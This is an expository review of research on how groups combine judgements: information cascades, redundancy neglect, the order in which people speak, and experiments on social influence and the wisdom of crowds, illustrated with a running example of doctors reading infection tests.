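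Chingoma and Haret consider a group whose members speak only for an answer they think strictly better than the current winner. They prove that the group is guaranteed to choose the best answer, however the evidence is distributed, only if that answer has at least *n* times as much evidence as its nearest rival, where *n* is the size of the group. With Karim's two negative tests, the three doctors would need six positive ones for this guarantee. This is a worst case, and Chingoma and Haret's simulations suggest that the group is less likely to go wrong when evidence for the different answers is spread in similar ways.

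### Exchanging verdicts in rounds

Some discussions produce agreement without anyone learning new facts. In *Voting, deliberation and truth*, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2016) modelled such discussions on the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which jurors who have all heard the same case vote repeatedly until they agree. Each member has a competence and a separate ability to judge how competent the others are. After every vote, members update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, weighting each colleague's vote by that colleague's estimated competence. The model represents the arguments between votes only by making members better at judging one another over successive rounds.

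Hartmann and Rafiee Rad find that this process leads to consensus, can track the truth as majority voting does, and is sometimes more reliable than a vote. The theory of weighted votes suggests why. If everyone in the earlier panel of one expert and four weaker members can recognise the expert, they will all adopt the expert's answer and do better than a simple majority. A group whose members are equally competent and judge independently cannot gain in this way.

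The model also assumes that in every round, votes are independent given the truth. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad consider this plausible for rational people, but it is hard to defend once people have responded to one another. Suppose the three doctors split two to one and know that each has competence 0.7. After one exchange of votes, all three assign probability 0.7 to the majority's answer, which is the correct probability given their votes. In the next round, each hears two votes for that answer and treats them as new evidence, so confidence rises to 0.927, and a round later to 0.986. The doctors are now almost certain of a verdict that is still only as reliable as the original vote and rests on three tests that disagreed.

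Deliberation can also introduce a bias of its own through the order in which people speak. In *Anchoring in Deliberations* (2018), Hartmann and Rafiee Rad find that the first speaker has a disproportionate influence on the outcome, even when members are rational within ordinary limits. They derived this mathematically for groups whose members regard one another as equally reliable, and used simulations for mixed groups.

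A simple calculation shows how such an effect can arise. Ines, Jonas and Karim each have an estimate of how many patients are infected. They speak in that order, and after each statement the two listeners move their estimates halfway towards the speaker's. By the time Jonas and Karim speak, half of each one's estimate comes from Ines. After one round, Ines's first estimate makes up 54 percent of the group's average, Jonas's 29 percent and Karim's 17 percent. If the three first estimates were equally good and independent, the group's average would now be about as accurate as a simple average of 2.5 such estimates instead of three. Further rounds cannot undo this, because Ines's first estimate already makes up at least half of each person's current estimate.

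In *Anchoring as a structural bias of deliberation*, Braun, Rafiee Rad and Roy show that early speakers can have more influence than later ones even when everyone is fully rational. They simulated groups discussing how to rank several options and found that speaking order had a stronger average effect than the other factors they compared, which included the speakers' social influence and the popularity of their opinions. Because the simulations concern preferences, they don't show how often speaking order leads a group to a false answer. If Ines, Jonas and Karim reported the patients they had examined instead of their estimates, they could combine the same records whoever spoke first.

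## Do people notice that others have copied?

When several colleagues agree, an ideal Bayesian works out how much of their agreement is new evidence and how much is copying. Experimenters have found that real people make two errors. They sometimes trust others too little and rely on what they saw themselves, and they sometimes overlook the copying and count one person's evidence several times. These errors have opposite effects on a majority.

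### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory of cascades with two urns. One held two light balls and one dark ball, and the other held two dark balls and one light ball. The experimenters picked an urn at random without revealing which. Participants took turns to see one ball from it privately, with a two-in-three chance that the ball was the urn's more common colour. Each then told the others which urn they thought it was, and earned money if they were right.

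If the first two people name the same urn, the third should name it too, whatever ball they see. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses were lopsided enough to justify one. At this accuracy, one cascade in five is wrong even if everyone reasons perfectly and follows their own draw in a tie.

Professionals as well as students can follow a mistaken crowd. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite field experiments at the Chicago Board of Trade in which financial professionals followed others' incorrect choices instead of their own signals.

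A cascade doesn't show how the people in it reasoned. As Eyster and Rabin (2010) point out, someone who treats every earlier guess as independent evidence makes the same choices in this game as an ideal Bayesian, and differs only in confidence. After five matching guesses, the ideal Bayesian is 80 percent sure of the urn, while the person who treats the guesses as independent is 97 percent sure. Someone who always follows their own draw also makes the same choice as a Bayesian whenever that draw agrees with the crowd. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, designed an experiment to tell people who follow their own draw apart from Bayesians, and found that "follow your own signal" explained their data much better than Bayesian reasoning did.

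### How strong must the contrary evidence be?

An ideal Bayesian abandons a private signal as soon as it is more likely to be wrong than right. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 cascade experiments and found that the average participant abandoned theirs only when the odds against it exceeded 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, participants did so less than half of the time.

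To find out when following others was better, Weizsäcker had to allow for the mistakes that earlier participants actually made. He did this by taking everyone in the same experiment who had the same signal and had seen the same earlier choices, and counting how often that signal was wrong.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, showed that this count is affected by luck. In some situations, an unusual number of people may have received misleading signals by chance, with no way of knowing it. In four experimental conditions, the count even implied that the first person in line, who has only a private signal, should bet against it. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also applied the method to hypothetical players who judge the evidence correctly but sometimes make mistakes when choosing, and these players looked biased towards their own signals too.

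Ziegelmeyer and colleagues therefore used the signal accuracies the experimenters announced and estimated only people's behaviour from the data. Their dataset contained 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, and about 95 percent of it was also in Weizsäcker's collection.

| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being wrong at which half of participants abandon their own signal | 0.68 | 0.61 |
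| Participants who follow others when that is better | 44 percent | 60 percent |

The bias remains, but it is smaller and less costly than it first appeared. A chance of 0.61 corresponds to odds of about 1.6 to 1. People earned 87 percent of what the best choice would have paid when they should have followed others, and 93 percent when they should have followed their own signals. The same three researchers then ran a single experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, in which the tendency to favour one's own signal nearly disappeared.

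### Counting one test many times

*Redundancy neglect* means treating others' choices as independent evidence when they partly copy one another. In Eyster and Rabin's model, people realise that a colleague's judgement reflects evidence, but not that the colleague has also been listening to others. Eyster and Rabin attribute this to inattention and doubt that people actively believe everyone else is incapable of learning.

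The consequences are easiest to see when people state probabilities. Suppose the doctors speak in turn, and each says how probable an infection is. Every test has accuracy 0.7, but the doctors know this only of their own, so any figure they hear might come from a single test. Ines and Jonas have positive results, and everyone after them has a negative one:

| Doctor | Test | A naive doctor says | The tests so far support |
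|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Positive | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Jonas | Positive | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| Karim | Negative | 0.845 | 0.70 |
| Lena | Negative | 0.967 | 0.50 |
| Fifth | Negative | 0.999 | 0.30 |
| Sixth | Negative | above 0.9999 | 0.155 |

Karim hears 0.70 from Ines and 0.845 from Jonas and multiplies the two sets of odds, although Jonas's figure already includes Ines's test. Lena repeats the mistake with three colleagues. She ends up counting Ines's test four times, Jonas's twice, and Karim's and her own once each. If ℓᵢ is the logarithm of the factor by which person *i*'s own evidence multiplies the odds, the naive person in place *t* arrives at

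$$\log(\text{odds}) = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} 2^{\,t-1-i}\,\ell_i \;+\; \ell_t$$

The correct sum would give every ℓᵢ a weight of 1. Here the tenth doctor counts Ines's test 256 times.

With tests of equal strength, Ines's result outweighs all the later results that a doctor hears about, because 2 + 1 is less than 4, 4 + 2 + 1 is less than 8, and so on. The doctor's own test can at most cancel the evidence that the others seem to provide. Eventually a second test agrees with Ines's, after which confidence in her result grows towards certainty. The whole line is therefore right with probability 0.70, however long it is. If ideal Bayesians heard such statements, the twenty-first doctor would be right with probability 0.974.

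### Certain and wrong

A Bayesian is seldom very confident in a wrong answer. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand, the probability of becoming at least *q* confident in the wrong one is at most (1 − *q*)/*q*, which is about 1 percent for 99 percent confidence. Eyster and Rabin prove that this limit holds whatever the evidence and whatever people see of one another, so no theory of rational herding can explain why many groups are very sure of something false.

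Naive herders have no such limit. Eyster and Rabin simulated people whose evidence varied in strength in the same way as the scans described earlier. Rational people in this situation always find the truth eventually, but naive ones became certain of the wrong answer in about 11 percent of runs. The tenth naive person already gave the true answer a probability of 0.05 or less in 11 percent of runs, compared with 0.2 percent for the tenth rational person.

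A doctor with only one scan is wrong 25 percent of the time, so even naive listening makes a typical late member more accurate. But the majority of a long line, like a typical late member, is right at most 89 percent of the time, whereas the majority of 101 doctors who judged their scans separately would almost never be wrong.

Extreme confidence can also leave people who listen to others worse off than someone who knows nothing. Suppose each person's penalty is the fourth power of the difference between the probability they state and the truth, which is 0 or 1. Someone who knows nothing and always says 0.5 has a penalty of 1/16. A naive herder's penalty is eventually 0 in 89 percent of runs and 1 in the other 11 percent, an average of about 1/9. Eyster and Rabin also consider three people who speak in rotation for ever and receive new evidence at every turn. All three may become certain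 of something false, even though each would have learned the truth alone.

Eyster and Rabin's proof that naive beliefs always end in certainty, right or wrong, contained a gap. They had to rule out a perfect balance between the evidence for the two answers in the long run, but showed only that the balance is never perfect at any one step. The imbalance could differ from zero at every step and still shrink to zero. Sánchez Peña (2026) repaired the proof in an e-comment on *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*. The first person's evidence can have any strength within a continuous range, and only one value would balance everything that comes later, so the probability of a perfect balance in the long run is zero.

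Naive people do no harm if each hears only the person immediately before them. That person's figure already reflects all the earlier evidence, and they have no other person's figure to multiply it by, so they count no evidence twice.

### Reports with a common source

To avoid double counting, people may have to move their beliefs away from an opinion they have heard. Suppose Jonas and Karim both hear Ines's probability and then state their own at the same moment. Lena hears all three. By the earlier formula for overlapping evidence, she should multiply Jonas's odds by Karim's and divide by Ines's. Given what Jonas and Karim say, the higher Ines's probability of an infection, the lower Lena's should be. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) restate Eyster and Rabin's 2014 result that, in virtually all settings, rational people should imitate only a little and should often do the opposite of some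 of what they see.

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people can make such corrections when the reports come from computers, so that trust in other people plays no part. For example, four sources might estimate a quantity at 100, 40, 40 and 40, where the best estimate is the average, 55. A participant sees the 100 and three reports that each average the 100 with one of the other estimates, so the numbers on the screen are 100, 70, 70 and 70. Anyone who knows how the reports were produced can recover the three 40s, but simply averaging the numbers on the screen gives 77.5.

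Enke and Zimmermann measured neglect on a scale from 0, for a correct answer, to 1, for an answer that ignores the overlap completely. The median participant scored 0.68, which would mean an answer of about 70 in the example. Participants who received independent reports scored 0.05, so ordinary arithmetic errors don't explain the neglect. Lack of effort doesn't explain it either, because the median was still 0.65 when the stakes were much higher. In a simpler version of the task, the median fell to 0.00, although individuals still differed widely.

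People can evidently correct for overlap when the problem is simple enough for them to notice it. Overlap between real sources is rarely that easy to notice. Enke and Zimmermann's main example is the news media, where different reports retell the same stories. In an earlier version of the study, they also found that failing to correct for overlap affected prices in an experimental market.

### Half weight for other people

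*Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence* (Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues, 2021) compares the two errors directly. The 2018 version describes an experiment very close to the doctors' situation. Participants judged whether a good was worth 0 or 100, using private signals of accuracy 0.7 (up to 0.71 in some sessions). In groups of four or ten, they took turns stating a probability instead of making a yes-or-no choice. Everyone after the first person did so twice, once after seeing the earlier statements and again after seeing their own signal. The experimenters could therefore measure what people took from others separately from what they took from their own evidence.

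The median participant gave each earlier signal from others about the same weight, 0.49, with no sign that the earliest had more influence. Ideal Bayesians would give each of these signals a weight of 1, and naive herders would give the earliest by far the most weight. At a weight of 0.49, a colleague's positive signal multiplied the odds by about 1.5 instead of 7/3. People gave their own signals a weight close to 1.

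Participants discounted only the evidence that came from other people. When 30 participants saw a series of signals directly, they gave all of them roughly full weight. Angrisani and colleagues call the bias overconfidence, but they favour the interpretation that people doubt whether others read their own signals correctly. Eyster and Rabin had suggested another cause, that people don't fully work out what evidence lies behind a choice. They had also argued that if people simply overrated their own signals, the first person in line would be too confident as well, but in Angrisani and colleagues' experiment the first person was not.

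Redundancy may be unusually easy to handle when people answer one at a time, since each answer updates the last. Angrisani and colleagues discuss a 2015 experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which participants only had to add up everyone's signals. When they answered one at a time, a large share did this perfectly, and they did not undervalue others' signals. But when four people answered at once, later participants had to subtract some of what they saw. Most did not, and the later answers became far too extreme.

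Results from experiments with yes-or-no choices are less consistent. In a 2004 study, Kübler and Weizsäcker found that participants made both errors, reading too little into each earlier choice and failing to realise that earlier choices had influenced one another. They later found that longer cascades were harder to break, which fits naive counting but not Bayesian reasoning. But people who merely count choices should do equally well whether they see the full sequence or only the totals. Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck compared the two in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*. According to Angrisani and colleagues, participants did much better with the sequence, so they must have made some use of the order.

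### Opposite effects on the majority

Suppose the doctors again give yes-or-no diagnoses, but each counts a colleague's test at slightly less than half the weight of their own, as Angrisani and colleagues' median participant did. If Ines and Jonas have both said "infected" and Karim's test is negative, it just outweighs their two positive ones, so he says "healthy". As before, he gives up some of his own accuracy, but later doctors learn his test result. A herd now needs a lead of three instead of two, which raises its long-run reliability from 0.845 to 0.927. In a panel of seven, the majority is right with probability 0.870, compared with 0.834 if everyone reasons correctly and 0.874 if all seven vote separately.

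This is another form of the benefit of mild overconfidence, but it depends on the numbers. With a weight slightly above one half, Karim would follow the others and the advantage would disappear. The advantage is more robust when the evidence is weaker. If the tests had accuracy 0.6, the odds against Karim's test would be 1.5 to 1, below both Weizsäcker's threshold and the lower one of Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, so the average participant in either analysis would keep to their own test.

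Redundancy neglect does harm even when it changes nobody's diagnosis at first, because it makes doctors overconfident. After ten diagnoses of "infected", an ideal Bayesian is only 84.5 percent sure, so a negative laboratory test with accuracy 0.9 would change their mind. A naive doctor treats the ten diagnoses as ten separate tests that agree, which gives odds of almost 4,800 to 1, and would dismiss the negative result. Wrong herds therefore persist even when new evidence should easily break them.

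Distrusting others does not correct this problem. Eyster and Rabin point out that people can give others too little weight overall and still give the earliest voices far too much weight relative to later ones. In a large group, these relative weights matter more than the overall weight. If a long line of doctors state probabilities and each doctor halves the weight of every colleague's test, the colleagues' tests still count equally, and the doctors will almost surely find the truth. If each doctor instead doubles the weight of each earlier test relative to the next, they are right 70 percent of the time.

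When people speak one after another and can see the order, the evidence suggests that they moderately distrust what earlier speakers said rather than naively counting each opinion as independent, though later work suggests that this distrust is only modest. When several sources draw on one another and speak at once, as in a newspaper market or a large network, the evidence suggests that people overlook the overlap and count the same information more than once, which is called redundancy neglect.

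## Experiments on judging again before the count

In many experiments on social influence, participants first answer alone, then see one another's answers or talk, and then answer again. The first answers show what the group would have concluded without social learning, so researchers can compare them with the later answers.

The results depend on the kind of question. For a numerical question, such as the length of a border, the group usually takes the mean or median of its members' estimates, and for a yes-or-no question it goes with the majority. Influence that improves an average estimate can strengthen a wrong majority.

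### What convergence does to an average

Researchers usually measure the error of an estimate by its squared distance from the truth. The error of the group's average then obeys a simple identity, which Scott Page called the diversity prediction theorem:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

Diversity here is the variance of the estimates. The three doctors estimated that 10, 20 and 60 percent of a hospital's patients were infected. If the true figure is 45 percent, their average of 30 is 15 points too low, so the collective error is 15 squared, or 225. The average individual error is 692 and the diversity is 467.

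If all three now adopt the average, diversity falls to zero and the average individual error drops to 225, but the collective error stays the same. If they instead settle on 24, as they did when Karim had less influence than the others, the collective error rises to 441, even though the average individual error still falls from 692 to 441.

Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, looked for this pattern in six earlier experiments with 2,236 trials, each consisting of one group answering one question. Estimates moved closer together in 90 percent of the trials. People who revised their estimates usually became more accurate, and in most settings this was true even when the group's average got worse. But in networks with one dominant member, when the average got worse, people who revised were about as likely to lose accuracy as to gain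 it. Studies therefore disagree partly because some measure the accuracy of individuals and others measure the accuracy of the group.

### Agreement without better estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested 144 students in Zurich in groups of 12. The students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. Between estimates, they saw either nothing, the group's average or everyone's estimates. They earned money only for accuracy, so they had no financial reason to conform.

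When students saw others' estimates, their own estimates converged, but the collective error did not fall significantly. They also became more confident than students who had not seen others' estimates.

The choice of average matters a great deal for questions like these, because most people guess too low and a few guess far too high. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the arithmetic mean of the first estimates was 2,644. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which gives huge guesses less weight by averaging the logarithms of the estimates. It was 132 for this question. Across all the questions, the geometric mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in 77 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for the arithmetic mean.

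The students who were shown an average saw the arithmetic mean. This was usually much too high, while the geometric mean was slightly too low, so seeing the arithmetic mean pulled the group's estimates upwards, towards the true value. Lorenz and colleagues think this explains a slight fall in collective error in that condition.

They also measured how central the truth was among the 12 estimates. Their indicator is 6 if the truth lies between the two middle estimates, and 0 if it lies outside the whole range. Seeing others' estimates lowered it by about one point. The drop matters to an official who uses the range of expert opinion to judge what is possible. But the indicator can fall without anyone becoming less accurate. When the three doctors all adopt 30, the truth falls outside their range, although their average has not changed and none of them has moved further from the truth.

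Later researchers drew a more favourable conclusion from the same data. Farrell showed in a reply that individual error had fallen. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) used simulations to argue that the experiment was too small to detect a realistic improvement in the group's average. The lack of a significant improvement is therefore weak evidence that influence cannot help an average. This objection does not apply to the finding that confidence rose.

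### The network and the person at its centre

Becker's dissertation also reports a larger experiment, which Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published in 2017. Its 1,360 participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal or the number of candies in a jar. In groups of 40, they gave a first estimate, then twice saw the average of their contacts' estimates and revised their own. In 13 groups, everyone had the same number of contacts. In another 13, one randomly chosen person had far more contacts than anyone else. Eight control groups revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's.

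The table shows how the error of each group's mean and median changed between the first estimate and the last:

| Group | Error of the mean | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of contacts | −10 percent | −12 percent |
| Central person pulled towards the truth | −43 percent | −48 percent |
| Central person pulled away from the truth | +19 percent | +32 percent |
| Control | No significant change | No significant change |

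In the networks with equal contacts, average individual error fell by 23 percent, compared with 3 percent in the control groups. In networks with a central person, the mean and median did not change reliably when Becker averaged over all questions, because gains and losses roughly cancelled.

A central person does not have to be accurate to help. If the truth is 100 and the group's average is 90, someone who says 120 is further off than the average but still pulls it in the right direction.

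In the averaging model described earlier, the mean does not change when everyone has equal influence. In the experiment, the mean improved because accurate people changed their estimates less. Suppose the three doctors see their average of 30, and everyone moves halfway towards it. The new estimates are 20, 25 and 45, which still average 30. If Karim, whose 60 was the closest to the true 45, keeps his estimate, the average rises to 35. Becker found that people with larger errors made larger revisions, even after allowing for how far their estimates were from those of their contacts. The more strongly a group did this, the more its mean improved.

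Pilgrim and Becker derive a formula that covers both kinds of network, if people average as the model assumes:

$$\frac{\text{change in the group's average}}{\text{standard deviation of the first estimates}} = c \times r$$

Here *c* is the standard deviation of people's influence divided by its mean, and *r* is the correlation between influence and first estimates. When the doctors settled on 24, *c* was 0.28 and *r* was −0.98, because Karim had the highest estimate and the least influence. If everyone has equal influence, *c* is zero and the average cannot move. Unequal influence can move the average in either direction, depending on who has more of it.

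However, people may not average one another's estimates at all. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (Madirolas and de Polavieja, 2015) describes people as typically moving towards the more common values, and the title of *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* (2026) suggests something similar. If five people say 20, 20, 20, 30 and 60, their average is 30, but the most popular estimate is 20. If they move towards 20, their average will fall even though nobody has special influence.

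### Choosing whom to follow

In most real groups, people choose whom to listen to. *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues, 2020) reports two online experiments on such choices, each with about 700 participants. Over 20 rounds, groups of 12 estimated the correlation in a scatter plot. Some members saw clear plots and others saw plots with few points or misleading outliers, but nobody knew how good anyone's plots were. After ten rounds, the experimenters reshuffled who saw which kind of plot.

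In the first experiment, everyone learned after each round how well they and others had done. Some participants had three fixed contacts, while others could choose up to three people to follow and change them every round. Groups that could choose had 18 percent less error in their mean estimate, and their members' own estimates had 17 percent less. The reduction in the mean's error grew to 40 percent in the last five rounds before the reshuffle and the last five of the game, when groups had had time to find their best-informed members.

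The second experiment varied the feedback while letting everyone in a network choose whom to follow. Showing people only their own results reduced the error of the mean by 11 percent compared with no feedback, though this difference could have been due to chance. Showing them everyone's results reduced it by a further 16 percent. In simulations, the advantage of choosing whom to follow disappeared as feedback about others became less reliable.

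Influence became concentrated in these groups too, but on people who had been accurate, whereas Becker and colleagues had picked their central people at random. Accurate participants also resisted influence more. But the task made it unusually easy to learn whom to trust, because the same people had good information for ten consecutive rounds and everyone saw the right answer after each one. A jury, by contrast, decides one case and may never find out whether it was right.

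Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that whether influence helps depends on both the network's shape and how the first estimates are distributed. Burton et al. (2024), in *Algorithmically mediating communication to enhance collective decision making*, used an algorithm to control who saw whose estimates. The algorithm could improve the group's estimate without access to the correct answer, but whether it did also depended on people's first estimates.

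### Why a better average can come with a worse vote

People who exchange estimates can all move to the average, but people who exchange yes-or-no votes can converge only on one of the two answers, usually the one most of them already favour.

Asking for estimates first does not solve the problem if the group then votes. Suppose the hospital must close a ward if more than 40 percent of patients are infected. The true figure is 45 percent, so the ward should close, but two of the three doctors estimate less than 40 and vote "no". They then all talk and settle on 35. Their average estimate has moved closer to the truth, from 30 to 35, but now all three doctors vote for the wrong answer instead of two.

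With a limit of 25 percent, the discussion would have turned a wrong majority into a correct unanimous vote. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021) give the general rule in *The Crowd Classification Problem*. If people reach a consensus estimate, the first majority grows unless the limit lies between the median of the first estimates and the consensus, whatever the true answer is. The median matters because it always lies on the majority's side of the limit.

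Becker and colleagues tested this on data from three earlier experiments, including those by Lorenz and colleagues and by Becker, Brackbill and Centola. They tried many possible limits for each question, and in 76 to 84 percent of cases the rule correctly predicted whether the majority would grow. One group estimated the calories in a meal that contained 729. At first, 74 percent of their estimates were below 600. After they saw one another's estimates, 84 percent were below 600, even though the average rose from 435 to 466.

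The group's mean estimate improved in 72 percent of the trials run by Lorenz and colleagues, although they had found no significant fall in the size of the collective error. The two results are compatible because the percentage counts small and large changes equally.

### Seeing the votes of others

Becker and colleagues also ran a new experiment with 60 groups of 20 people. Participants answered a yes-or-no question, saw how others had answered, and then answered again. One group was evenly split at the start. The rest changed as follows:

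| First majority | Groups | Share of correct votes rose | Share fell | No change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 33 | 27 | 0 | 6 | +9.3 points |
| Wrong | 26 | 4 | 17 | 5 | −6.3 points |

In one group, 53 percent of people chose the wrong answer at first, and 74 percent did when they judged again. A group like this looks far more certain than its evidence justifies.

Becker and colleagues conclude that influence undermines the accuracy of votes, and recommend that people vote independently. But they measure accuracy by the share of people who vote correctly, not by whether the majority is right. No majority that started out right became wrong, and at most four wrong majorities became right, so the reliability of majorities hardly changed. The typical participant became slightly more accurate, because the gains in the first row of the table outweigh the losses in the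 second. The main harm was misleading confidence, which matters if an official treats a large majority as strong evidence.

People who were wrong at first changed their answers 21 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for people who were right. When people gave estimates, this kind of difference improved the average. When they voted, it did not correct the groups that started out wrong, where more people switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

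In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, Frey and van de Rijt (2021) asked people in turn which of two answers was correct. When participants could see how often earlier participants had chosen each answer, they were right more often individually, but their majorities were wrong more often. Herding theory predicts both results.

Frey and van de Rijt's appendix gives results by session for 25 questions, which most people probably get right on their own. In the first four sessions it lists, people who saw the earlier choices produced 78 correct majorities out of 100, and people who did not see them produced 91. Independent voting did at least as well in every session.

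The two experiments differ in when influence begins. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, all 20 people voted before anyone saw a result, so the first majority reflected everyone's own judgement. When people vote one after another, two or three early mistakes can sway everybody else. According to the European University Institute's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, Frey and van de Rijt also ran an online experiment with larger groups, in which 100 people answered each question in turn. The groups eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but never on difficult ones.

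### Many small discussions

Showing people each other's answers works much less well than letting them discuss those answers. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) tested discussion on 5,180 people at a live event. Everyone first estimated eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

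The average of four group answers had 49 percent less error than the average of 1,400 people's first estimates. A single group answer was no better than the average of five separate estimates, and the average of two was no better than the average of ten separate estimates.

Averaging more individual estimates would not have improved accuracy much further, because many of them erred in the same direction, as jurors do when their shared evidence is misleading. Navajas and colleagues found that group answers were less biased than the average of the members' first estimates. The groups held separate discussions, so their remaining errors differed and could partly cancel.

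The same reasoning applies to sampling people after a discussion. Estimates had become more alike within each group and further apart between groups. Taking each revised estimate from a different group gave 26 percent less error than taking five from each group.

Second thoughts alone do not explain the gain, since revising reduced the crowd's error by less than 3 percent on the four questions that nobody discussed. Navajas and colleagues also could not reproduce the groups' accuracy with any of seven simple rules for combining the first estimates, such as taking the median or following the most confident person. In a follow-up, 100 participants rated "we shared arguments and reasoned together" as a description of what they had done, and the average rating was 7.7 out of 10. This is self-reported, but it fits the failure of the simple rules.

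These were numerical questions, but when people vote, dividing them into small groups can make the final verdict less reliable. If 25 doctors with competence 0.7 vote separately, their majority is right with probability 0.983. If they instead form five groups of five, and each group casts one vote for its majority's answer, the final verdict is right with probability 0.967. To match the 25 separate votes, discussion would have to raise each group's reliability from 0.837 to about 0.871, if the groups remain independent.

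Some evidence suggests that discussion can correct yes-or-no judgements. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human judges correct themselves when choosing between two competing statements. The paper relates its results to work by Baccini and colleagues, who found that small groups can track the truth better than large ones when people are biased. But Becker and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis of jury deliberations in which the initial majority usually prevailed, although jurors could argue as long as they liked.

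### When the confident people are wrong

Four conditions recur in the successful cases: the majority is right at the start, no arbitrary person dominates, the more accurate people are more confident or harder to sway, and feedback shows whom to trust. Equal influence protects an average from one person's mistake, but it lets a wrong majority grow. A correct minority needs more influence per person than the majority to reverse that growth.

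Becker and colleagues calculate that if 60 percent of a group is wrong, each member of the correct minority needs on average more than 1.5 times the influence of a majority member for the minority to prevail. If 80 percent is wrong, the figure is four times. Confidence could supply this influence if the people who were right were reliably more confident. But for yes-or-no questions, Becker notes, confidence seems to go with being right only when the majority is already right. When the majority is wrong, its members may also be more confident than the minority.

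*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* supports this worry. In the experiment, people could revise their answers anonymously after seeing those of others. A group's final accuracy depended strongly on how "tricky" the question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently but wrongly. A difficult question isn't tricky if people know that they don't know the answer. Most of the learning came from participants who were willing to say they were undecided.
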